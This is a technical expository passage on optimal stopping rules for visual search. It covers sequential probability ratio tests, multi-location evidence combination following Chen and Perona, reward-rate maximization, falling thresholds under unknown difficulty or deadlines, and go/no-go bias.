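Bayraktar and Kravitz (2012), in *Quickest Search over Brownian Channels*, set out the continuous problem with separate penalties for the two errors, both in units of time. Call them η_M for a miss and η_F for a false alarm, and let the thresholds on the log odds be −B for "absent" and A for "present". While the observer looks, p moves randomly with a variance of 2m p²(1 − p)² per second. Because V is concave, this movement lowers the expected cost of what is still to come. Between the thresholds, the reduction exactly pays for the time:

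m p²(1 − p)² V″(p) = −1.

At each threshold, V must also join the straight line for the corresponding answer without a kink. These conditions determine both thresholds:

e^A − e^(−B) + A + B = η_F m,

e^B − e^(−A) + A + B = η_M m.

If the penalties are equal, so are A and B, and both lines reduce to the earlier equation. Here is what happens with m = 4 and even priors when a false alarm still costs 5 seconds but the cost of a miss rises from 5 to 20:

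| | Miss costs 5 s | Miss costs 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds for answering "absent" | −2.69 | −4.29 |
| Log odds for answering "present" | 2.69 | 2.58 |
| Miss rate | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Mean time with a target | 0.59 s | 0.62 s |
| Mean time without a target | 0.59 s | 0.94 s |

Almost all the change is in the threshold for "absent". The observer used to give this answer once the probability of a target had fallen to 6.4%, and now waits until it is 1.3%. The threshold for "present" moves slightly towards zero. Answering "present" carries the same risk as before, but continuing to search has become less attractive, since it may end in a heavily penalized miss or take a long time.

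The observer therefore achieves the lower miss rate mainly by spending extra time on target-free displays. With a fixed look of 0.6 seconds, the same change in penalties would lower the miss rate from 13.7% to 4.2% but raise the false-alarm rate from 13.7% to 32%. Keeping the old thresholds of ±2.69 would give a total risk of 1.38 seconds, compared with 1.10 seconds for the new ones.

### Where the proof fails

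The derivation works because a single number, p, contains everything about the past that matters for the future. According to Chen, this assumes that the observer knows the probability model that produces the evidence and that the model stays the same over time.

If the display fades, the model must also include time, because later looks are less informative. Being at 75% after ten looks is then worse than being at 75% at the start. If the noise in one look carries over into the next, the observations are not independent, and the observer needs to remember the latest reading as well as p.

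A limit on the number of looks also makes the decision depend on time, because an observer with one look left has fewer options than one with ten. The concavity argument still applies. In *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, the region for continuing is an interval at every stage, but its endpoints can change between stages.

The observer may also not know how strong the signal would be. An SPRT is optimal only for the two distributions that define it, and it can be slow when the truth is in between. In Lehmann's example, an SPRT decides whether a success rate is 40% or 60%, with error rates of 0.5%. If the true rate is 50%, it takes 170 observations on average, while a fixed-sample test needs 160. When the observer has a prior over many possible strengths, the best thresholds generally change with time. *Bayesian sequential testing of the drift of a Brownian motion* (2015) shows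 this for continuous evidence, and *Bayesian sequential composite hypothesis testing in discrete time* (2021) shows it for separate observations. A long look without a clear result suggests that the signal is weak, so further looking is worth less than it seemed at the start.

When the target could be in any of M places, "present" no longer corresponds to a single distribution. Two displays can have the same p even though the evidence for a target is concentrated at one location in the first and spread over many in the second. The next look is likely to change p by different amounts in the two cases, so the observer needs to know more than p to decide whether to take it.

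## When to stop looking at several possible locations

With M bars, at most one of which is the target, the observer has the same three options as with a single bar. In Chen and Perona's model, the observer keeps the eyes fixed on the centre and sees all the bars at once, so the observer doesn't have to decide where to look but must still combine evidence from M locations into one answer.

### Combining evidence across locations

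Let Z_l be the logarithm of the local likelihood ratio at location l. As after a fixed look, the likelihood ratio for the whole display is the average of the local ratios. Chen, Navalpakkam and Perona (2011), in *Predicting response time and error rates in visual search*, apply the logarithm of this average to evidence that accumulates over time:

S = ln[(exp(Z_1) + exp(Z_2) + … + exp(Z_M)) / M].

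With even priors, S is also the log odds of presence. Otherwise the observer adds the log prior odds, as for a single bar.

Suppose that the local value is 2 at one location and −1 at all the others, and that the priors are even:

| Set size M | Average local ratio | S | Probability of presence | Probability that a target, if present, is at the leading location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.39 | 2.00 | 88% | 100% |
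| 4 | 2.12 | 0.75 | 68% | 87% |
| 12 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 49% | 65% |

The leading bar looks equally target-like in all three displays. But with twelve bars, a target had only one chance in twelve of being at that location, and the other eleven locations provide mild evidence against a target. An observer who was fairly confident with four bars is therefore undecided with twelve.

Although each Z_l is a sum of independent steps, S is not. Chen and colleagues point out that the observer cannot update S from only its old value and the new evidence. In the display with twelve bars, a gain of 1 at the leading location raises S from −0.05 to 0.70, while the same gain at one of the other locations raises it only to 0.01. The observer must therefore keep all the local values, even to calculate the probability of presence after the next look.

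### When the distractors or the set size are unknown

The local ratios compare the target with a distractor, so the observer needs to know what distractors look like. Their appearance sometimes varies from display to display. In one of Chen and Perona's examples, an animal searches for camouflaged prey in a field of tall grass. The grass has the same texture throughout, but the animal doesn't know the texture beforehand.

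The optimal observer infers the type of distractor from the whole display. It calculates the probability of each possible type given all the evidence, assuming there is no target. It also calculates what the average local ratio would be if each type were the true one. The likelihood ratio for presence is the mean of these averages, weighted by the probabilities of the types. For example, if one type has a probability of 90% and an average ratio of 3, and another has a probability of 10% and an average ratio of 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.75.

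Chen and Perona use the same method for an unknown set size by treating an empty place as a kind of distractor, a "blank". If bars can fill 3, 6 or 12 of the twelve places, the three hypotheses differ in how common blanks are. This is an approximation because it treats each place as blank or filled independently of the others, so the number of bars would vary around 3 or 6 instead of being fixed. Chen and Perona consider the resulting bias negligible, since an observer can normally tell a blank from a bar at once.

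A less demanding method, which Chen describes in his thesis, is to assume the average set size, 7 in this example, on every trial. An observer who does this and recognizes all the blanks always divides the sum of the local ratios by 7. The resulting likelihood ratio is 12/7 of the correct value in displays with twelve bars and 3/7 of the correct value in displays with three.

### Why the probability of presence is not enough

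With two locations, the best choice can differ between states that have the same probability of presence. In the state (0, 0), the evidence at both locations is neutral. In the state (ln 2, −∞), the evidence favours a target at the first location by two to one, and the observer has completely ruled out the second. S is 0 in both states, so with even priors the probability of presence is 50%.

Suppose that a reading is right three times out of four, as in the small example with a single location, and that each look now gives one reading from each location. An error counts as much as five looks.

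| | State (0, 0) | State (ln 2, −∞) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a target at location 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Probability of a target at location 2 | 25% | 0% |
| Error rate if the observer answers now | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate after one more look | 31% | 25% |
| Cost of answering now, in looks | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Cost of looking once more, then answering | 2.56 | 2.25 |
| Best choice | Answer | Look again |

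In the first state, a target-like reading from one location often comes with a distractor-like reading from the other, so the observer learns little about whether a target is present. In the second state, the observer can ignore the readings from the second location, so its noise does no harm. One more look is therefore worth taking in the second state but not in the first. Planning several more looks doesn't change this for the first state, because at these costs the observer should answer after the next readings, whatever they are. No rule that uses only S can make the right choice in both states, because S is the same in both.

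The difference grows with the number of locations. Suppose that evidence arrives continuously with drift rate m at every location, and let q_l be the current probability that there is a target at location l. The probability of presence p, which is the sum of all the q_l, then moves with a variance of

2m(1 − p)²(q_1² + q_2² + … + q_M²)

per second. For one location, this is the variance given earlier, 2m p²(1 − p)². If p is divided equally among M locations, the variance is M times smaller than if a single location accounts for all of it. The observer's opinion about presence then changes more slowly, and a second of looking is worth less.

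### The exact rule and the cost of computing it

To find the best rule, Chen and Perona apply dynamic programming to the whole list of local values, Z = (Z_1, …, Z_M). Let P₀(Z) be the probability that the target is absent, given the evidence so far. With even priors, this is 1/(1 + exp(S)). Let R(Z) be the lowest expected cost from now on, with one error as the unit, and let C_time be the cost of a second. Then

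R(Z) = min { 1 − P₀(Z), P₀(Z), C_time δt + E[R(Z′)] }.

The terms are the expected costs of answering "absent", answering "present" and looking for a short time δt longer, in the same order as in the equation for V. Z′ stands for the local values after that time. (One sentence in the paper calls P₀ the probability of a miss, but the equation only makes sense if it is the probability of absence.)

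To calculate the third term, the observer considers M + 1 possibilities: no target, or a target at one of the M locations. With even priors, the probability of a target at location l is

exp(Z_l) / (M + exp(Z_1) + … + exp(Z_M)).

Z_l tends to rise if the target is at location l and to fall if the target is elsewhere or absent. The local values determine the probability that the target is at each location or absent, as well as the distribution of the next evidence, so the observer can forget everything else about the past.

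As with a single bar, the best choice in a given state does not change during the trial, because the time already spent does not affect the remaining options. Chen and Perona confirmed this numerically. They forced an answer at a distant deadline, worked backwards from it in steps of 10 milliseconds, and moved the deadline further away until the solution for the first ten seconds stopped changing. A deadline of 15 seconds was typically enough.

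With two locations, the boundaries between looking and answering are fixed curves in a plane with Z_1 on one axis and Z_2 on the other. With three locations they are surfaces in a three-dimensional space, and each further location adds a dimension, which makes the boundaries much harder to compute. Chen and Perona divided each local value into 2,000 steps between −10 and 10, which gives 4 million states for two locations. The same grid would have 8 billion states for three locations and 16 trillion for four, and the recursion requires an average over possible next states for each one. They solved only the two-location case, and they write that the method does not scale to more than three dimensions.

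### Divided evidence never calls for more certainty

Part of the best rule can be derived without computation. As with a single location, the expected loss from a fixed plan for further looking is a weighted average of its losses in the possible cases. Here the cases are that the target is absent, at location 1, at location 2, and so on.

Suppose that an observer with only one location left to consider should answer "present" at a probability of 94%. In one state, the target is at location 1 with probability 94% and otherwise absent. In another, it is at location 2 with probability 94% and otherwise absent. In both states, no plan for further looking has a lower total risk than answering "present". If the two states are mixed equally, the target is at each location with probability 47%. The total risk of any plan, including answering "present" immediately, is then the average of its total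 risks in the two original states. Further looking still doesn't lower the total risk, so the observer should answer "present".

The same reasoning applies to "absent" and to any number of locations. Once S passes a threshold that is optimal for a single location with the same drift rate, the observer should stop, however the evidence is divided among locations. When it is divided, the observer may need to stop sooner. The table shows an extreme case, in which an observer with one candidate location should look again at 50%, but an observer with two equal candidates should stop and guess.

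### Chen and Perona's conjecture

Because they could not compute the boundaries for many locations, Chen and Perona proposed a formula for them. Let τ₊ and τ₋ be the best upper and lower thresholds for a single location with even priors and the same cost of time. Computing these takes only a one-dimensional recursion. Their observer answers "present" when

(1/a₊) ln[Σ exp(a₊(Z_l − ln M))] ≥ τ₊,

answers "absent" when

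(1/a₋) ln[Σ exp(a₋(Z_l − ln M))] ≤ τ₋,

and otherwise keeps looking. The sums run over all M locations, and a₊ and a₋ are two positive constants.

If both constants are 1, both left sides equal S, and the rule is Wald's SPRT applied to S. A larger constant gives more weight to the leading location. As the constant approaches infinity, the left side approaches the largest Z_l minus ln M, which depends only on the leading location. The conjecture is that the best observer runs two tests at once, with a different constant for each answer.

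The constants make no difference when all locations but one are ruled out. Both left sides then equal Z_l − ln M, the log odds that the target is at the remaining location l. The observer compares these log odds with τ₊ and τ₋, as in the single-location problem, which is why Chen and Perona chose these thresholds.

For evidence that is still divided, they had no derivation, and they fitted the constants to the exact boundaries for two locations. Chen's thesis gives the following values, each fitted over four prices of an error between 2 and 20 seconds:

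| Drift at the two locations, per second | a₊ | a₋ |
|---|---|---|
| ±2 and ±2 | 1.50 | 4.61 |
| ±4 and ±4 | 1.50 | 3.87 |
| ±8 and ±3 | 1.38 | 3.54 |
| ±15 and ±3 | 1.38 | 3.62 |

Chen and Perona call the match between the fitted and exact boundaries excellent, but they did not prove the conjecture. They write that they do not know why two scaled tests should describe the boundaries or how the constants depend on the task, so anyone using the rule must search for good constants numerically.

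Suppose the lower constant a₋ is 4 and the threshold τ₋ is −2.69, which is best for a drift rate of 4 per second and an error penalty of 5 seconds. An observer with one candidate location left answers "absent" when the probability of a target has fallen to 6.4%. If there are two locations and both are equally plausible, the observer already answers at about 10%. The mixing argument requires this probability to be higher with two plausible locations than with one.

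The formula as printed cannot be exactly optimal for any a₊ above 1. With a₊ = 1.5 and τ₊ = 2.69, an observer with one candidate location answers "present" when the probability that the target is present reaches 93.6%, but an observer with two equal candidates waits until 94.9%. By the mixing argument, the second observer should stop at 93.6% at the latest. The formula also conflicts with Chen and Perona's own comparison of the boundaries for two locations, where an SPRT on S with the thresholds τ₊ and τ₋ waited too long before both answers. With a₊ above 1, their rule would wait even longer before "present". A misprint could explain this. For example, their computations may have used the inverse of the printed constant, about 0.67, which is below 1. Some a₊ below 1 might give the exact boundary, but the mixing argument doesn't establish this.

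### What statisticians have proved

Fellouris and Tartakovsky (2012), in *Almost optimal sequential tests of discrete composite hypotheses*, study the same decision with several sensors that monitor different areas. At most one area contains a signal, and the task is to decide whether any area does, without identifying which one. Statisticians call "present" a composite hypothesis here because it covers one distribution for each possible location.

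The exact rule with the lowest total risk has no simple structure, but some simpler rules are provably asymptotically optimal, which means that they approach the best possible performance as the permitted error rates shrink towards zero. Under these rules, the observer stops when a weighted sum of the local likelihood ratios rises above one limit, or when another weighted sum, possibly with different weights, falls below a second limit.

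When there is a signal, the mean number of observations exceeds the minimum by no more than a constant, whatever the weights and wherever the signal is. As the error rates shrink, the minimum grows, so this excess becomes a negligible fraction of it. When there is no signal and all the sensors are equally informative, the ratio of the mean to the minimum still tends to 1, but the difference may keep growing. The observer can answer "absent" only when the highest of several fluctuating totals has fallen far enough, which adds a delay that increases with the square root of the log of the required accuracy.

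If the weights suit the prior and the sensors, and the limits suit the costs, then as the cost of an observation goes to zero, the difference between the rule's total risk and the lowest possible risk becomes negligible compared with that cost. If the sensors are identical and the signal is equally likely to be in each, the two sets of weights are the same up to a constant factor. Both sums are then proportional to the average likelihood ratio, and the rule is an SPRT on S.

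An observer who compares S with two well-chosen constants is therefore almost optimal when time is penalized lightly relative to errors and all locations are alike. This is because long trials usually end with one location much more plausible than the others, and S then contains nearly all the relevant information. The theorem doesn't determine how light the penalty has to be, and it doesn't guarantee near-optimal performance for an observer in a hurry, who often has to answer while several locations are still plausible.

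### Simulations with equally clear locations

Chen and Perona compared four rules by simulation:

| Rule | Evidence used | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled tests ("a-SPRT") | Two scaled versions of S | Best thresholds for one location |
| Plain SPRT | S | Best thresholds for one location |
| Optimized SPRT | S | The pair that gives the lowest risk in the search task |
| Separate local decisions ("Hardmax") | Each Z_l on its own | Best thresholds for one location |

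An observer that decides separately at each location answers "present" as soon as it judges that any location contains a target, and "absent" once it has judged that every location contains a distractor. This is the same as using the scaled tests with infinite constants.

For two locations, Chen and Perona could compare the boundaries with the exact solution. Separate local decisions led to "absent" too early and "present" too late. They also tested whether a threshold on S that changes during the trial could reproduce the best rule. If it could, all trials of the same length with the same answer would end at the same value of S. In 1,000 simulated trials under the best rule, the final values of S were spread out instead, so no such threshold exists. (The spread was not large in absolute terms. For each answer, the axis in Chen's plot covers only about 0.2 units of log odds.)

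Boundaries that differ greatly may still give similar risks, because an observer may rarely reach the places where they differ. In an easy task, one local value usually rises while the other falls, so the two are seldom high together. Chen and Perona therefore also compared the total risk. They used displays of up to 25 locations, a drift of ±12 per second at each, and 10,000 runs for each estimate. They counted a second of looking as 0.2, 0.5 or 1 error, so one error was equivalent to 5, 2 or 1 seconds of looking.

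Separate local decisions had a higher risk than the scaled tests at every cost of time. The plain SPRT was clearly worse than the scaled tests when the cost of time was high. Optimizing its thresholds removed most of that difference. The optimized SPRT was almost indistinguishable from the scaled tests when the cost of time was low and slightly worse when it was high, and its response times and error rates were similar to theirs. Chen and Perona plot these risks but don't report the differences as numbers.

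No exact solution is available for more than two locations, so none of the observers compared here is the true ideal observer. The scaled tests achieve a certain risk, so any rule with a higher risk is not optimal. It is unknown how much lower the risk could go.

Separate local decisions performed poorly in the later study but well in the earlier one by Chen and colleagues, probably because the thresholds differed. In the earlier study, Chen and colleagues replaced the sum in S by its largest term, which amounts to letting each location decide separately, and found almost the same trade-off between speed and errors as with the full S. They searched for the best pair of thresholds for each display, with 3, 10 or 30 items and target error rates of 1%, 5% or 10%. In the later study, the local decisions used thresholds meant for a single location. Fellouris and Tartakovsky also found that a rule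 based on the largest weighted ratio performs essentially as well as one based on the weighted sum, when both have the same weights and suitable limits.

The sum still has a practical advantage because the value of S at the threshold directly gives the probability of an error, regardless of the number of bars or how different the target is from the distractors. When Chen and colleagues kept the thresholds constant across displays, error rates stayed about constant for the observer who used S but varied considerably for the observer who used only the largest local value. The second observer would need new thresholds for each kind of display.

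### When some locations are clearer than others

The simple test works less well if evidence accumulates faster at some locations than at others. Suppose two locations have drift rates of 10 and 1 per second, the penalty for an error is equivalent to 2 seconds, and the priors are even. By the formula for a single location, an observer who has ruled out the slow location should stop when the log odds reach ±2.69. An observer who has ruled out the fast location should stop at ±0.49, because looking longer at the slow one reveals too little to be worth the time.

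If the fast location turns out to hold a distractor while the evidence at the slow one is still neutral, the odds of a target are 1 to 2, and S is −0.69. This is below −0.49, so the best observer answers "absent" at once. The observer accepts missing most targets at the slow location because finding them would take too long. An SPRT on S uses one pair of thresholds for both situations. Depending on which location the thresholds suit, the observer either wastes time on the slow one or makes avoidable errors at the fast one.

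Chen and Perona extended their formula to this case by multiplying each local term by a factor c_l, the threshold at a reference location divided by the threshold at location l, with a separate factor for each of the two answers. When only one location is left, the observer uses the thresholds that are best for that location. The printed version uses "≥" in the conditions for both "present" and "absent". The condition for "absent" should use "≤", since otherwise strong evidence for a target would lead the observer to answer "absent".

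Fellouris and Tartakovsky's weights have a similar effect. For the answer "present", the authors divide each location's prior probability by a measure of how informative the location is, and for "absent" they multiply by the same measure. An uninformative location then needs less evidence for either answer. Unlike Chen and Perona's extension, this version has been proved nearly optimal when each observation adds very little to the total risk.

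Chen and Perona compared the rules by simulating two locations with drift ratios of 5:1, 10:1 and 20:1, using 1,000 runs per estimate. Both the optimized SPRT and separate local decisions had a higher risk than the scaled tests, and the gap widened as the ratio increased. Separate local decisions produced nearly the same trade-off between speed and errors at both locations, while the other two rules were less accurate at the slow location but saved time overall. The optimized SPRT and the scaled tests had similar response times and error rates, so it may be hard to tell from speed and accuracy which of the two an observer is using.

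This comparison does not include the plain SPRT because the two locations have different best thresholds, and Chen and Perona saw no obvious way to reduce them to a single pair.

### Related problems and their solutions

Several related search problems have been easier to analyse exactly. *Optimal Real-Time Detection of a Drifting Brownian Coordinate* (Ernst, Peskir and Zhou, 2018) solves one with three continuous streams of evidence, exactly one of which contains a signal. The observer must decide which stream contains it and is penalised at a constant rate for the time taken. Even without the option of answering "absent", the solution is complicated because the stopping boundaries rise in some places and fall in others.

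Ekström and Wang (2020), in *Multi-dimensional sequential testing and detection*, consider problems in which each location may contain a signal, independently of the others. The observer might have to judge every location, for example, or be free to choose one and judge only that. For a large class of these problems, Ekström and Wang prove that the lowest expected cost is concave in the probability that any one location contains a signal when the other probabilities stay fixed. This restricts the shape of the stopping regions but does not give a formula for them. The result does not transfer directly to a search for at most one target, where evidence for a target in one place is also evidence against a target everywhere else.

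Fellouris and Tartakovsky (2016), in *Multichannel Sequential Detection*, show that the asymptotic approach still works when the number of signals is also unknown. As both error rates go to zero, rules based on a weighted average or a maximum of likelihood ratios approach the shortest possible mean time to a decision. This result does not require successive observations to be independent.

Research on choices between several options has also produced boundaries that depend on more than one total. According to *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making*, Tajima and colleagues used dynamic programming to find the best rule for choosing among three options when the reward is the value of the chosen one. The boundaries are curved. They also change with time, unlike those in Chen and Perona's search task, where the observer knows in advance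 how strong the evidence from a target will be. In the choice task, the values are unknown.

Boundaries of different shapes can also perform equally well. For decisions among more than two alternatives, *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* reports a continuous family of boundaries that all maximize reward among those that do not change with time. With some of these fixed boundaries, the amount of evidence at the moment of decision varies with the length of the trial, so the boundaries appear to move. If the same is true of search, a low simulated risk is weak evidence that the scaled tests have exactly the right shape, and seeing people answer at a lower S on longer trials does not establish that their thresholds fall with time.

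## Deadlines, reward rates and unknown difficulty

For a single location, constant thresholds are optimal only if every second adds the same amount to the risk, the strength of the evidence is known, and the observer can look for as long as necessary. Many tasks don't meet all three conditions. The total-risk function also includes a weight on time but doesn't specify how to set it. In a long run of trials, the task can determine that weight.

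### What a second could earn elsewhere

Suppose that a subject earns one point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and has an hour to earn as much as possible. Each second spent on one trial leaves a second less for the others. The subject should therefore maximize the reward rate,

ρ = (1 − error rate) / (E[T] + T₀).

E[T] is now the mean time spent collecting evidence. T₀ is the rest of each trial, made up of the non-decision time (sensory delay and movement) and the pause before the next display.

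Maximizing this ratio is a special case of minimizing the total risk. Let ρ* be the highest rate that any rule can achieve. For every rule, the average reward per trial, 1 − error rate, is then at most ρ*(E[T] + T₀). Rearranging gives

error rate + ρ* E[T] ≥ 1 − ρ* T₀.

The right side is the same for every rule, and the rule that earns ρ* reaches it exactly. That rule therefore has the lowest total risk when each second counts as ρ* errors. Since ρ* is the average reward per second, the error price η = 1/ρ* is the average time it takes to earn a point. Dayanik and Yu (2013), in *Reward-Rate Maximization in Sequential Identification under a Stochastic Deadline*, prove this for any number of hypotheses, with a different reward for each.

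For continuous evidence and even priors, putting this price into the earlier equation for the threshold A gives

e^A + A = 1 + mT₀.

With a drift rate m of 4 per second, the best observer behaves as follows:

| Rest of the trial T₀ | Threshold A | Error rate | Mean looking time | Points per second | Error price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.79 | 31% | 0.07 s | 1.20 | 0.8 s |
| 1 s | 1.31 | 21% | 0.19 s | 0.66 | 1.5 s |
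| 2 s | 1.95 | 12% | 0.37 s | 0.37 | 2.7 s |
| 5 s | 2.90 | 5% | 0.65 s | 0.17 | 6.0 s |

Here, a delay that no rule can change strongly affects which rule is best, whereas it has no effect when the penalty per unit of time is fixed. When the delay is long, an error wastes a rare opportunity, so the observer should look carefully. When the next trial comes almost at once, the observer should answer quickly and accept many errors. With no delay, A would be zero and the observer should guess continuously. Dayanik and Yu exclude this case by assuming that each answer takes some time to register.

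### Solving for the rate and the rule together

The observer needs ρ* to find the best rule, and needs the best rule to find ρ*. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, solve for both together. Let W(p, t) be the expected net gain from time t until the start of the next trial, when every second carries a charge of ρ. With one point for a right answer, their recursion becomes

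W(p, t) = max { 1 − p − ρT₀, p − ρT₀, E[W(p′, t + δt)] − (c(t) + ρ)δt }.

The terms are the values of answering "absent", answering "present" and continuing to look for a short time δt. The function c(t) covers any extra cost of looking, such as effort, which the observer does not incur during the pause.

At the right value of ρ, the average reward from a trial equals ρ times its average duration, so W is zero when a trial starts. A positive W at the start means the guess for ρ was too low, and a negative W means it was too high. In the example with T₀ = 2 seconds, suppose the first guess is 0.5 points per second. The best rule for that value of ρ earns 0.83 points in a cycle of 2.27 seconds, or 0.367 points per second, and W is −0.30. Using 0.367 as the next guess gives a rule that earns 0.370 points per second, which is already the maximum to three decimal places.

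The same recursion can handle a time-out after errors. If a wrong answer delays the next trial by t_p seconds, the penalty for that answer increases by ρt_p points.

As a result, the thresholds now depend on the prior. Under a fixed penalty per second, rare targets change only the observer's starting belief. Here they also make the task easier, which raises the reward rate, so each second spent deciding forgoes more reward. If targets appear on 20% of trials instead of 50%, with T₀ still at 2 seconds, the best rate rises from 0.37 to 0.41 points per second, and the observer stops at a certainty of 86.3% instead of 87.6%.

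The thresholds are still constant within a trial if c does not change and the observer knows the strength of the evidence.

Researchers who use reward rate as the benchmark don't have to guess η, because the experiment's rewards and timing determine it. However, they must assume that subjects want to earn as much as possible per second. That assumption was uncertain for the six people whose data Drugowitsch and colleagues analysed, because their pay did not depend on their performance.

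### When the observer doesn't know how hard the trial is

Drugowitsch and colleagues were mainly interested in tasks that mix easy and hard trials. In their example, the observer watches a cloud of dots and reports whether some of them are drifting together to the left or to the right, while the others jump around at random. The evidence is weaker when fewer dots drift together, and the observer does not know in advance how many will.

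Let x be the total evidence so far, which changes by μ per second on average, with a variance of 1 per second. A positive μ means motion to the right. If the observer knows the strength |μ| but not the direction, the log odds of "right" are 2|μ|x, however long it took to collect the evidence. If μ instead varies between trials according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², then

P(right) = Φ(x / √(t + 1/σ²)).

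Now the probability also depends on the elapsed time. With σ² = 2, a total of x = 1 after half a second gives an 84% chance that the motion is rightward, but the same total gives 76% after 1.5 seconds and 69% after 3.5 seconds. Strong motion would usually have produced a larger total by the later times, so the motion is probably weak, and noise could easily have produced a total of 1.

This alone does not make the thresholds on the probability fall, since the observer could simply wait for a larger total. They fall because further looking also becomes less informative. Write p for the probability of "right", z for the matching value of x/√(t + 1/σ²), and φ for the normal density. While the observer looks, p moves with a variance of

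φ(z)² / (t + 1/σ²)

per second. At the same p, this is half as large after 1.5 seconds as after half a second. When the strength is known, the variance at a given p does not depend on time. As the probability moves more slowly, the observer has to pay for more seconds to get the same expected improvement. The effect on the best rule is the same as if the evidence stayed equally informative and the price of looking rose.

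Drugowitsch and colleagues computed the thresholds numerically. When the strength was known and the cost was constant, the thresholds were constant, as in Wald's test. When the strength was unknown, they fell towards 50%, even though the cost per second stayed the same. They fell faster when strong motion was rare, when the cost of looking rose during the trial, and when the pauses between trials were short. A short pause makes it more worthwhile to abandon a hard trial, because the next one may be easier and will start soon. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) start from this theory in their experiments with people, reported in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*.

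A threshold can be constant when measured in total evidence and still fall when measured in probability. In the example, an observer who always stops when the total evidence x reaches 1 or −1 is 84% certain when answering after half a second, but only 69% certain when answering after 3.5 seconds. To keep the certainty at 84%, the threshold on x would have to double over those three seconds.

The best rule is the same on every trial because it can use only the probability and the time, but accuracy still depends on difficulty. An observer who stops at x = ±1 is right on 98% of trials with a strength of 2 and on 73% of trials with a strength of 0.5. Late answers come mostly from hard trials, so overall accuracy falls with response time even if the threshold on x is constant. To detect a falling threshold, researchers have to look at one difficulty at a time. Within each difficulty, accuracy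 is the same at all response times if the threshold is constant and declines with response time if the threshold falls.

### When time may run out

A deadline makes the thresholds fall even if the observer knows how strong the evidence is. The small example, in which readings are right three times out of four, shows why. At a lead of 1, the expected loss from answering equals the loss from the time taken by 5 looks, and without a deadline the observer should look again.

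If only two looks are left, looking again at a lead of 1 has a total risk of 4.5 and is still worthwhile. If only one is left, the total risk of looking again is 6, so the observer should now answer at 75% certainty. Once no looks are left, the observer must answer even at 50% certainty.

The deadline can also be random, or seem so because people cannot time it exactly. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, study an observer who knows only the distribution of the deadline. If it arrives before the answer, the trial ends with a penalty. They prove that the range of probabilities at which the observer keeps looking never widens, under two conditions:

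- If the deadline has not yet come, the chance that it comes at the next moment must not decrease over time.
- The penalty for missing the deadline must be at least half the cost of an error, which is the expected cost of a guess at even odds.

The core of the proof compares an observer at probability p now with one at the same p a moment later. The earlier observer can copy any plan the later one might use for further looking, with equally informative readings and no greater chance of running out of time at any step. So if looking is worthwhile for the later observer, it is also worthwhile for the earlier one.

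Both conditions are necessary for this argument. If the deadline comes either very early or very late, the observer can be more careful again once the risk of an early deadline has passed, and the thresholds may move apart. If the penalty for missing the deadline is very small, an undecided observer may prefer to let time run out rather than guess.

If a deadline that has not yet come is equally likely to come at every moment, the thresholds stay constant, because an observer who is still looking after ten seconds faces the same future as at the start. Dayanik and Yu find constant thresholds for this kind of deadline. It is a counterexample to Frazier and Yu's claim that the thresholds must eventually meet whenever the deadline is certain to come at some point. Their proof assumes that the chance of the deadline coming at the next step rises to 1, but here it stays constant.

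Frazier and Yu also numerically solved a task in which each reading was right 55% of the time and the deadline came after about 40 readings. Greater uncertainty about the deadline made the thresholds fall earlier, because the danger of missing it started earlier. People with a poor sense of time should therefore answer sooner and make more errors than people who can time the deadline well, even if they see equally well. An earlier average deadline or a larger penalty for missing it also made the thresholds fall earlier. The shift grew only with the logarithm of the penalty, because answering slightly earlier makes a late answer much less likely.

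### When "absent" means not responding

In a go/no-go task, the subject presses a key if the target is present and does nothing if it is absent. A press ends the trial, but a subject who decides that the target is absent must wait for the deadline. Shenoy and Yu (2012), in *Strategic Impatience in Go/NoGo versus Forced-Choice Decision-Making*, use this difference to explain why people press too readily in such tasks. People make more false alarms, miss fewer targets and respond faster than they do when the same task has a key for each answer.

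If τ is the time of the press, or the deadline if there is no press, the total risk in errors is

R = π P(no press | present) + (1 − π) P(press | absent) + c E[τ].

This has the same three components as before, but the observer can no longer save time by deciding early that the target is absent. An observer who has to wait anyway can keep collecting evidence, so there is no lower threshold and the only decision is whether to press now.

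In one of Shenoy and Yu's simulations, the deadline comes after 40 time steps and each step costs 0.01 errors. A press at the start therefore saves up to 0.4 errors in waiting time. At time t, pressing has an expected cost of 1 − p, while never pressing has an expected cost of p + 0.01(40 − t). Pressing is the cheaper of the two when

p > (1 − 0.01(40 − t)) / 2,

which is 30% at the start, 45% after 30 steps and 50% at the deadline. The best threshold is higher than this for most of the trial, because the observer has a third option, to wait for more evidence and perhaps press later. But the saving from a press pulls it down most strongly at the start. As the deadline approaches, there is less time to save, and the threshold rises. Just before the deadline it collapses to 50%, because little further evidence can arrive and the observer should press if a target is more likely than not.

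Because the threshold starts low, the observer presses quickly on weak evidence. In the simulations, this led to more false alarms than misses and faster responses than in the two-key task. Shenoy and Yu compare this with an experiment by Bacon-Macé and colleagues, in which people judged whether a briefly shown image contained an animal. False alarms and misses were about equally common with two keys, but false alarms were more common in the go/no-go version. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found that the bias was stronger when target-free trials were rare and weaker when they were common. The simulations gave the same pattern with an unchanged threshold, because the prior moves the starting point closer to the threshold or further from it.

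These comparisons are only qualitative. Shenoy and Yu measured time in arbitrary steps and used different parameters for the two experiments, so the match shows that a rational observer could have such a bias, but not that people's bias is the right size. Their explanation also requires that a press makes the next trial start sooner. If trials started at fixed intervals, an early press would save no time.

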